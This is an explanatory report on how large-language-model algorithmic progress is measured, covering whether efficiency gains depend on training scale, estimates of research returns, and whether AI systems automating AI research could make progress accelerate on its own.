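*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that three often-quoted numbers agree only by coincidence, because they describe different things. The first is the 2024 study's halving time of eight months. The second is a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic progress was worth about 4-fold a year. The third comes from a study of prices, which found that the cost of running a model of a given quality fell about 3-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition.

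The price study concerns inference, which means running a trained model. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the fall in its cost. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, and then 10^24 FLOP to train a small one that learns from it, performs almost as well and costs a tenth as much to run. Users see a tenfold fall in price, but the developer has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, so training has not become more efficient.

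For training, Byrnes separates improvements to the core learning method from four other kinds of progress: techniques that let models handle longer texts, engineering for particular hardware, better data, and changes that are hard to express as a saving of compute, such as reasoning or the ability to process images. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the choice of good settings for it, compute savings from improvements to the core method have been less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This fits the finding in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the innovations it tested gave small gains that didn't depend on scale.

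Gains from making better use of hardware are especially easy to count twice. In one of Byrnes's examples, a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, which are harder to coordinate, and utilization drops to 40% until its engineers bring it back up to 60%. The engineers could fairly claim a 1.5-fold improvement, but a forecaster who had already counted the extra chips at 60% would count that improvement twice by adding it. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure includes some gains of this kind, and he thinks there is a limit to them.

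As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small public project that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat cost $73, a fall of about 600-fold in seven years. He suggests that this could combine 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. Only the total is measured; Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, chose the other figures to show that his account is possible. On his split, everything except hardware contributed 100-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year, which drops to about 1.4-fold a year without the better data.

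## Do algorithmic gains depend on scale?

Estimates of algorithmic progress from published models usually assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Hans Gundlach and six co-authors tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with old and new methods, measured how much compute each method saved, and tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain that an earlier study had inferred from published models. They came close only by assuming that the largest savings grew with the size of the training run.

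*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in its first version, and its abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the same figure. The latest version, from November 2026, accounts for a gain of about 3,360-fold.

### Removing one improvement at a time

The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a working system to see how much worse it performs. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters (its adjustable numbers), replaced one component with an older equivalent, and retuned the learning rate, which sets how much the parameters change at each training step. They then compared how much compute the altered and unaltered models needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

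| Newer component | Older component | Compute saved by the newer one |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67-fold |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Cosine schedule for the learning rate | Earlier schedules | Less than 1.05-fold |

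For improvements that are hard to test in such small models, the researchers relied on other studies. These suggest at most a twofold saving from mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Better ways of splitting text into tokens might give a saving of about 1.7-fold, and better datasets perhaps threefold. Even with these included, the total gain the researchers could explain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

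### Savings that do not multiply

Forecasters often multiply separate efficiency gains, so that a twofold gain and a threefold gain make a sixfold one. To test this, the researchers compared a modern Transformer with a "retro" one that used four older components. Multiplying the four separate gains predicted that the modern one would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured gain was only 1.33 times. When they included the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, multiplication predicted a gain of 21.7 times and they measured 7.9. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7. The second comparison includes the first, so it adds little independent evidence.

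Components can depend on each other. Adam, on which AdamW is based, works well for Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs were trained with other optimizers. The researchers compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform much worse than it did in a Model T.

Suppose two improvements together cut the required compute fourfold, and removing either one from the finished system triples the compute it needs. Multiplying the effects of the two removals gives a gain of 9, which overstates the true gain of 4. Adding either improvement alone to the old system would have cut compute by only a factor of 4/3, and multiplying those two gains gives about 1.8, which is too low. Individual savings therefore can't be added up, even on a logarithmic scale, without knowing what else was in the system when each was measured.

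The measured shortfall may be exaggerated. The separate savings came from individual training runs, while the combined saving of 1.33-fold came from curves fitted through models of several sizes. When both are measured from individual runs, the four changes together give a 2.7-fold saving, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

### A gap that widens

The researchers next trained LSTMs, retro Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformers had from 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs from 1.6 to 11.2 million. All of them learned from a public collection of web text, with about 40 tokens of text per parameter. The researchers put equal effort into tuning the learning rate for each design, then fitted a power law to the best results:

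L = 1.9 + a · F^(−s)

The constant 1.9 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and the exponent s determines how quickly the rest falls.

If an old design has exponent s and a new one has s′, setting their losses equal gives the new design's compute-equivalent gain:

gain = constant · F^(1 − s/s′)

In this formula, F is the compute used by the old design. If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new design has the larger exponent, the gain grows with F. For example, if the new exponent is 0.10 and the old one is 0.07, the gain grows as F^0.3, so it doubles with every tenfold increase in F, even though nobody has improved the new design.

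The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at the highest target loss and 29 times as efficient at the lowest, so its advantage grew with scale. (The first version of the paper gave roughly 6 and 26.) The retro and modern Transformers had almost the same scaling exponent, as did models trained with Adam and with SGD. The large improvement therefore depended on scale, while the many small refinements gave roughly the same gain at every scale.

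Another improvement depends on scale for a different reason. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on larger models and relatively little on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, finding that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and his co-authors calculated the gain from this correction rather than measuring it. The old and new advice lead to similar results at some intermediate scale, but beyond that scale the old advice wastes more and more compute.

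### Rebuilding the historical total

To estimate the gain by 2023, the researchers extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which was the long-run trend value for notable models that year, not the size of the largest training run. They then scaled down the small refinements to allow for the interactions they had found, and multiplied three factors.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Running total | Share of the logarithmic gain |
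|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer scaled on Kaplan's advice | 352 | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 3.7 | About 1,300 | 16% |
| Improvements treated as independent of scale | 2.6 | About 3,360 | 12% |

The factors multiply together, so logarithms are a fair way to divide the gain among them. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it.

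The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better datasets and tokenisation, which the researchers left out because the evidence was too uncertain, could plausibly contribute about fivefold and close most of the gap. But that doesn't confirm the reconstruction, because the target is itself very uncertain. The paper's sensitivity analysis gives totals from 485 to 35,860, a range wide enough to include many other targets.

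Before the revision, Cunningham and colleagues summarised the findings as algorithmic progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The revised total works out at about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. That is a little below the usual estimate of threefold, but it is a very different kind of progress, because most of it came from using more compute with a design from 2017.

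### Progress compared with what?

Suppose a lab trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, with roughly four times the compute each time but no changes to the algorithm. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM would still grow by 63% a year, making it about 4.3 times as high after three years.

The progress disappears when the same models are compared with a dense Transformer, which uses its whole network for every token. The researchers assume that mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient as their dense equivalents at every scale, so growth is 0%.

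Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The comparison with an LSTM estimates how much more compute the lab would need if nobody had invented the Transformer. The comparison with a dense Transformer comes closer to measuring what recent research has added. Only the second helps much in estimating what researchers will achieve next year, and only if the reference is recent enough.

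The choice of baseline also affects estimates of cumulative learning. A forecaster who measured algorithmic efficiency against the LSTM would see it rise alongside research effort and could conclude that the research was productive, even though all the growth in this example would come from larger training runs. Comparing each year's methods with the previous year's at the same compute would avoid this mistake, but few public datasets allow that.

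### Small runs and long extrapolations

The researchers extrapolated their results far beyond their experiments. Assuming six FLOP per parameter per token, their largest Transformer run used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP and their largest LSTM run about 3 × 10^16. Extending the LSTM curve to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP requires extrapolating over a more than 400,000-fold increase in compute.

Small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the gain over such a long extrapolation. In the invented example above, the gain would grow about 50-fold over this range, but about 180-fold if the LSTM's exponent were 0.06 instead of 0.07. Similarly, between versions of the paper, the extrapolated gain from LSTMs to Transformers fell from 725 to 352, even though the measured gaps in the small experiments rose slightly.

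Independent estimates give some support to the lower figure. The first version had put the gain at about 91-fold for the compute available when the Transformer appeared in 2017. The study that produced the 22,000-fold estimate had suggested 60-fold, and Sanderson and colleagues put it at 20- to 50-fold near 10^19 FLOP.

Another weakness is tuning, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published little on how to scale LSTMs. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. SGD similarly seemed far worse than Adam for Transformers until researchers recently found settings that removed most of the difference. Gundlach and his co-authors did check some obvious problems. For example, switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, cut the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. A second LSTM layer made the results worse at both the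 smallest and the largest sizes tested. On the other hand, their base model was trained on passages of only 128 tokens. Transformers may have a larger advantage on longer texts, in which case the experiments understate it.

Cunningham and colleagues write that the results "show conclusively" that compute and algorithms are not independent factors. This wording seems fair for the direction of the effect, since the gap between LSTMs and Transformers clearly widened in the experiments, but it is too strong for the size of the effect at the frontier, because nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale for comparison.

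The experiments also cover only initial training on text. They do not include the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, or any direct comparison of datasets.

### Do newer methods depend on scale too?

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that improvements after the Transformer, starting with mixture-of-experts, probably also depend on scale. If so, the finding about the Transformer is of more than historical interest. The notes cite *Towards Greater Leverage*, which estimated a 7-fold gain over dense models at 10^22 FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts*, which estimated a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies the gain grew with compute.

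The two estimates disagree badly, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale, but both are well above the constant twofold saving in the historical reconstruction. The revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* acknowledges that gains from newer ways of scaling mixture-of-experts may depend on scale, but leaves these methods out because they came after 2023. If their gains do depend on scale, the comparison with dense Transformers would show some yearly growth instead of none, and a forecaster would have to use a mixture-of-experts model as the reference to get zero growth again.

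The evidence on reinforcement learning is much weaker. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so a small model that never solves a problem has nothing to learn from. The method may therefore work only above a certain scale. Forethought also points to studies in which small models stopped improving at a much lower level than large ones. Forethought considers scale dependence likely but acknowledges that no one has measured how the gain changes with compute.

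The effect of reinforcement learning would be hard to measure because it depends on the data and training that came before. Much of its value may also lie in helping models with unfamiliar kinds of problems, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

Some gains may shrink with scale. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that removing poor text helps when compute is scarce but eventually does more harm than good as compute grows. This is another reason to be cautious about the 12-fold saving from better data that Patel and Han found in their small models.

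### What happens to the capability equation

In the equation C = k · log(F) + b, a better algorithm increases b, which raises capability by the same amount at every scale. Ho and colleagues note that an algorithm could instead increase k, the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute. They kept k fixed because they had too few leading models at very different scales to test the alternative.

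Suppose an old recipe scores 100 on a capability index at 10^22 FLOP and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. A new recipe scores 104 at 10^22 FLOP and gains 12 points.

| | 10^22 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 100 | 130 |
| New recipe | 104 | 140 |

A lab that adopts the new recipe and also increases its compute a thousandfold goes from 100 to 140 points. If it scales up first, compute adds 30 points and the new recipe adds 10. If it changes the recipe first, the recipe adds 4 points and compute adds 36. Compute alone therefore adds 30 points and the recipe alone adds 4. The remaining 6 come from having both, and there is no correct way to divide them between the two.

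The same thing happens in the combined equation from the growth models. Suppose algorithmic efficiency A has one part, A₁, that works equally well at every scale and another that grows with compute, so that A = A₁ · F^u. Then

C = c₀ + k · (1 + u) · log F + k · log A₁

Past research can now raise capability in two ways. It can increase A₁, which helps every developer equally, or it can increase u, which helps developers with the largest training runs most. A forecaster can therefore no longer estimate the effect of research without knowing the compute.

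The three Llama families don't support a rise in k, since the newest had the lowest estimate, but they contain too few models to be strong evidence for or against it.

### Progress with compute held fixed

Scale dependence matters most for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing while research continued. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas for capability, which they measure here in multiples of effective compute instead of on a logarithmic index. The conventional one is C = A · F. Their extreme alternative is

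C = min(A, F) · F

where min(A, F) means the smaller of the two. With F at 100 and A at 10, capability is 1,000. Raising A to 100 increases it to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 achieves nothing until compute grows. If F then also rises to 1,000, capability jumps to a million, a hundredfold increase from ten times the compute. Research done while compute was short was not wasted, but it had no visible effect until the compute arrived.

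On this view, past progress would have been slower without growing compute. Using totals from the first version of Gundlach's paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency relative to an LSTM grew 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. Had compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have grown only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of that smaller gain came from the Transformer. A single invention gives little basis for estimating a steady rate, so progress at fixed compute could be far slower than a doubling every 13 months.

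There is also reason to expect faster progress. Forethought imagines that each level of compute opens up a new pool of useful methods. Past progress at small scale would then be weak evidence of how many methods remain to be found at today's scale, or at a much larger one. Researchers might have far more left to discover if compute stopped growing at 10^32 FLOP than if it stopped at 10^27.

Cunningham and colleagues add an explanation based on incentives. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute and looked for methods that would use it. If they faced a lasting compute shortage, they might focus on improving small training runs, as some academic labs already do. The historical record doesn't show how well that would work, because the leading developers have never had to try it for long.

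The same uncertainty affects proposals to limit AI development. One draft international agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP and restrict algorithmic research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Forethought argues that if most of that fall depended on growing compute, the cap would stay effective for longer than its designers expect and the research restrictions would be less necessary. But a plan to keep increasing compute while holding back algorithms would be harder to carry out, because in large training runs even developers who used a good new method badly would easily see its advantage.

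## How strong is the cumulative effect in AI research?

Researchers usually measure the returns to research with a number called r. Its value would matter most if AI systems took over the research, because better algorithms would let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips. If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, so the next round of research has more than twice the workforce and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, progress slows down. Published estimates of r range from about 0.25 to 7, depending on the field and on how researchers measure effort.

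### Research productivity in the wider economy

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the same rate of progress took more and more research in fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware. They also studied the American economy as a whole, measuring results by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They measured research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. Their own method gives 0.32.

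Falling research productivity means that β in Jones's equation is positive, so growth slows when effort stays constant, but r can still be high. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites estimates of r of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics chips, though it warns that both may be too high. If λ is 1, an r of 5 corresponds to a β of 0.2, which means that ideas get harder to find slowly enough for a modest increase in effort to make up for it.

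Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted Jones's equation to the same American data, with random yearly shocks added. They got an r of 0.25, close to the original figure. But effort and productivity rose so closely together that the 67 years of observations provide only about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. When they refitted the model 100 times to resampled data, λ was negative 6 times, which would mean more research slows progress. They also couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean research effort makes no difference.

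The figure of 0.32 depends on assuming that research drives productivity. The assumption is reasonable, but the data provide only a weak test of it, for the same reason Sahal gave for experience curves.

Deciding what to count as research effort is also difficult. Bloom and his co-authors considered studying the falling price of light, but gave up because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and they couldn't work out which research to include.

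### Estimates for software

Researchers can measure progress in software more directly, by running old and new programs on the same task. Erdil and colleagues studied how Stockfish, a free chess program, improved from 2013 to 2024. They converted its gains in playing strength into savings in computing time, treating each 100 points on the Elo rating scale as roughly halving the computing time needed. The improvement was mostly gradual, with a jump in 2020 when the developers added a neural network.

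Forethought collected central estimates of r for chess and several other fields, mostly from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |
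| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, and that range doesn't account for how poorly effort is measured. The estimate in the last row is much rougher. The median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year on problems with large datasets, while American computing jobs and degrees grew by about 7% a year, and Forethought got its estimate by dividing one figure by the other.

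The estimate of r can change greatly depending on how broadly effort is defined. Suppose a chess program's efficiency grows by 40% a year. If effort means the program's own team, which grows by 80% a year, r is 0.5, but if it means everyone worldwide who works on game-playing programs, a group that grows by only 10% a year, r is 4. Both groups plausibly contribute to the program, and a small new team can easily grow faster than its field.

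Forethought estimated that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole. It started from estimates like those in the table and raised them to account for gains they miss, such as better ways of using a trained model and abilities that earlier systems lacked. It thought each of these adjustments might double r, but had no measurements for either.

Ho and Whitfill later estimated r at between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research, measuring effort by the number of people who had published papers in each area. The 90% ranges were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only one of these lies wholly above the threshold of 1, so the data don't show which side of it AI research is on. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use these estimates for their projections in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

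### A model without accumulated research

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, explain the output of AI research without any term for past research. Their equation is

Y = B · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Here Y is output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and B is a constant. A 1% increase in computing power raises output by 0.2%, and a 1% increase in staff raises it by 0.8%. The exponents come from national accounts, not AI data. Pay makes up about 80% of the value added by American research and development firms, and in a competitive market each input's share of income should equal its exponent.

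Computing power doubled about every two years, or five times a decade. The equation raises computing power to the power 0.2, which turns five doublings into one, so it predicts that output doubles every ten years if staff numbers stay constant. The numbers of AI papers and patents doubled at about that rate. But an index that combines 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing rose over this period, although they assume in their model that it did not. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

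The equation fits five decades of data fairly well with only B adjusted, which suggests that a cumulative learning effect isn't needed to explain the long-run record. The fit doesn't rule out such an effect either, because each series has at most 26 observations and nearly all the series rise steadily, so many other equations would fit too.

The labour exponent of 0.8 is also doubtful for today's leading developers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay accounts for only about a third of the cost of developing a frontier model. By Douglas and Verstyuk's reasoning, the labour exponent would then be closer to 0.33, and hiring more researchers would add much less than their model predicts.

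### How rising compute inflates the estimates

Nearly all estimates of r for AI come from years when compute was growing quickly, and Chan and colleagues argue that this probably makes the estimates too high. Some of the measured gain in algorithmic efficiency may have come from using scale-dependent algorithms in ever larger training runs. Researchers also had more chips for experiments each year, so estimates that count only people attribute to them progress that came from the additional chips.

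An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose measured efficiency grows at 90% a year, and a third of that gain comes only from larger training runs. Suppose also that the number of researchers grows at 60% a year, and that experimental compute makes up half of research effort and grows at 120% a year.

| What the forecaster allows for | Efficiency growth due to research | Growth of research effort | r |
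|---|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Larger training runs | 60% | 60% | 1.0 |
| Larger training runs and experimental compute | 60% | 90% | 0.67 |

Even 0.67 is too high for a forecast in which only the number of researchers grows. Researchers account for half of effort in this example, so 1% more researchers raises effort by 0.5% and efficiency by only 0.33%. Estimates from the same history can therefore fall well above or far below the threshold.

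Forethought cut its range from 1–4 to 0.5–2 to allow for constant hardware. The size of this reduction is also a judgment.

Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out gains from training after the initial stage and from better tools around a finished model. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems could become better researchers as well as more numerous, and that mediocre researchers, however many there are, may not be able to replace one brilliant one. It would be hard to argue from this evidence that r is close to zero, but the evidence doesn't establish that r is above 1 at fixed compute.

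### When AI systems do the research

Forethought uses a simple example to show what happens once AI systems do all the research. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, so progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, so progress slows down. If it takes four papers, twice as many as the first doubling, the pace stays the same, which corresponds to an r of 1.

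Chan and colleagues estimate how fast progress could accelerate above that line. If the AI workforce grows in proportion to efficiency A, Jones's equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Averaging the results from Ho and Whitfill's three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The growth rate therefore rises by about 31% with each doubling of efficiency and is ten times as high after 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, those 8.5 doublings take about a year and a half.

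This result depends on the size of the exponents as well as on r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas a review cited by Erdil and colleagues found that extra researchers usually bring strongly diminishing returns. Halving both exponents leaves r at about 1.4 but halves the gap between them. Progress would then need 17 doublings, and about 32 months, to become ten times as fast.

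A further assumption is that AI systems do all the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that. In its model, better technology has two separate effects: it lets a developer get more research from each chip, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks complement each other, so a surplus of AI labour on some can't fully make up for a shortage of people on the rest.

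### A product of three elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that works without full automation. They ask whether progress could speed up by itself if people and chips stayed fixed while AI systems kept getting better at research. The condition is

r · m · k > 1

k is the slope from the capability formula, in ECI points per e-fold (2.72-fold) gain in algorithmic efficiency, and m is the proportional rise in research effort per extra ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI, which makes all three terms elasticities. Measuring capability on another scale would change m and k in opposite directions and leave their product the same.

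They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They set k at 6.5, the steep slope from Epoch AI's data. The condition then requires m to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that value, the loop exactly sustains itself. A 2.72-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points of capability, which raise research effort 2.72-fold. With r at 1, that increase in effort produces another 2.72-fold gain in efficiency.

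Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual value of m by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In an Anthropic survey, staff said that another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9% a point, which makes the product of the three terms about 0.56. Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

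The weakest input is m. It rests on people's impressions of their own productivity, and it combines a survey about one model with another model's score. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. Even if it were right, it would apply only to people's work. Research also needs chips for experiments, so total effort would rise less than fourfold.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole productivity gain had come in the last 8 points, m would now be about 17%, which is above the threshold.

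The uncertainty in r and k matters less than it seems to, because their errors partly cancel. Since r is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort, r · k equals the index points that better algorithms add each year, divided by the growth of effort. With the calibration's figures, algorithms add about 7 points a year. The shallower slope of 4 points, from the three Llama families, goes with a faster estimate of algorithmic progress, sixfold a year. Together they also give about 7 points a year, so the threshold stays near 15%.

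Combining Ho's guess of tenfold yearly progress with the steep slope would give a threshold of only 7%, below the estimated 9%. But algorithms would then add 15 points a year to the index, more than its entire recent rise of 14, leaving no gains to attribute to compute.

The growth of research effort is harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues had figures for all employees, not just researchers, and for the world's stock of AI chips, not just those that developers use in experiments. They found no public data on how much developers spend running AI systems for research. If that spending has become large, effort is growing faster than threefold a year, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

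They also suggest another way to estimate m. Earlier work on the trade-off between training compute and inference compute implies that one more index point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more AI labour. Multiplying that percentage by AI labour's share of research spending gives m, which makes the missing spending figures more important. For m to reach 15%, AI labour would have to account for at least half of research spending, even at the 30% end of the range.

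### How much are AI systems speeding up research?

AI systems almost certainly do more of the research than they did a year ago. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI systems' share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that they completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% by August 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must therefore have started at 1% or less.

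These figures measure how much developers use AI, which is only a rough indicator of how much it speeds up research. A company can have AI systems write most of its code and still wait just as long for experiment results. The growth in compute shows that OpenAI considers the work worth paying for, but a developer may also run many more agents because each one has become cheap.

Productivity figures are closer to what is needed for the calibration, but they differ from one another. The table converts each one into a gain per index point, using the same 16 points and assuming no gain at the start.

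| Evidence | Reported gain | Implied gain per index point |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, early 2026 | 1.4- to 2-fold | 2–4% |
| Anthropic staff's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview | About 4-fold | 9% |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8-fold | 13% |
| Needed for a self-sustaining acceleration | About 12-fold | 15% |

Even the count of lines of code falls short, and it is the least convincing of the three measures. AI systems may write longer programs than people would, and much code has little to do with new algorithms. The code figure also starts before February 2025, so spreading it over only 16 points probably exaggerates the gain per point.

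Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. A model that chooses well could keep a laboratory from wasting computing power on bad experiments, a benefit that would not show up in counts of code written.

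On the other side, METR tested how far AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small public language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Interviews with the volunteers suggested that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' first improvements cost less per 1%, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. This fits a model in which agents quickly find the easy improvements and then run out. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, so another AI model or a better set-up could change them.

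Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Such failures have a disproportionate effect if a person has to step in before the rest of a project can continue.

The evidence suggests that AI labour is speeding up research and that its contribution is growing, but not that the loop can sustain itself. Even below the threshold, the loop amplifies gains in efficiency. With a product of 0.56, each gain leads to another 0.56 times as large, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 times the original gain. A permanent 1% increase in human research effort would eventually raise efficiency by 2.3% instead of 1%. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate is therefore compatible with a loop that would slow down if the number of people and chips stopped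 growing.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

The loop could also weaken as AI labour becomes abundant, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day and that a researcher's daily work takes about 500,000 tokens. If AI systems matched human experts at today's running costs, they could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They would all have to share the same chips for their experiments.

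How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions. For example, if every project needs one researcher and ten chips, a laboratory with 100 researchers and 1,000 chips would gain nothing from more researchers. If the elasticity is high, extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, for example by planning experiments better and stopping failing ones early.

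Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices of AI companies. If companies switch heavily towards chips when chips become cheaper relative to researchers, the two are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu found that they were in their baseline model, but the elasticity was about zero in a second model that allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

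The two results differ so much because they count compute differently. Suppose a company's research compute triples in a year while its largest training run becomes four times as big. Measured in raw operations, its compute for experiments has tripled, but the number of full-scale experiments it can run has fallen by a quarter. Neither result is firm, because data on AI companies' wages and research compute are scarce.

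Forethought points out that better algorithms let experiments use less compute, so a laboratory can run more of them on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that this may not remove the bottleneck if useful experiments have to keep pace with frontier models. Better algorithms also make those models more capable, and researchers may no longer learn anything about the best systems from an experiment that now runs on a laptop.

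The outcome therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, but predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than finding out which of many new ideas will still work there. This is harder still because some methods help more at larger scales, so one that looks unimpressive in a small test may be the best at full size.

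If full-scale experiments turn out to be essential, m would fall towards zero as AI labour outgrew the supply of chips. Efficiency could still improve at fixed compute, but extra AI researchers would no longer make it improve faster.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could settle much of this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Because that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would move with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If most managers said that extra researchers would help only alongside extra compute, that would suggest that compute is a real bottleneck.

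## Do early choices and the order of discoveries have lasting effects?

Jones's equation doesn't account for the order of discoveries, but the same people with the same resources could end up with different technologies depending on who acted first. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including chance events, can have an important influence on its outcome. Economists still disagree about how often path dependence leads to a worse result than people could have achieved.

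### How chance can pick a winner

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers can use either side of the road. The more drivers choose one side, the better that side becomes for everyone else, so eventually all drivers use it. Which side wins may depend on something as small as a dog running into the road. The cause is increasing returns, meaning an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

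The best-known version of the model is in Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a single permanent choice. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Here is a version with invented payoffs, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters:

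| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + n_A | 7.5 + n_B |
| Type S | 7.5 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

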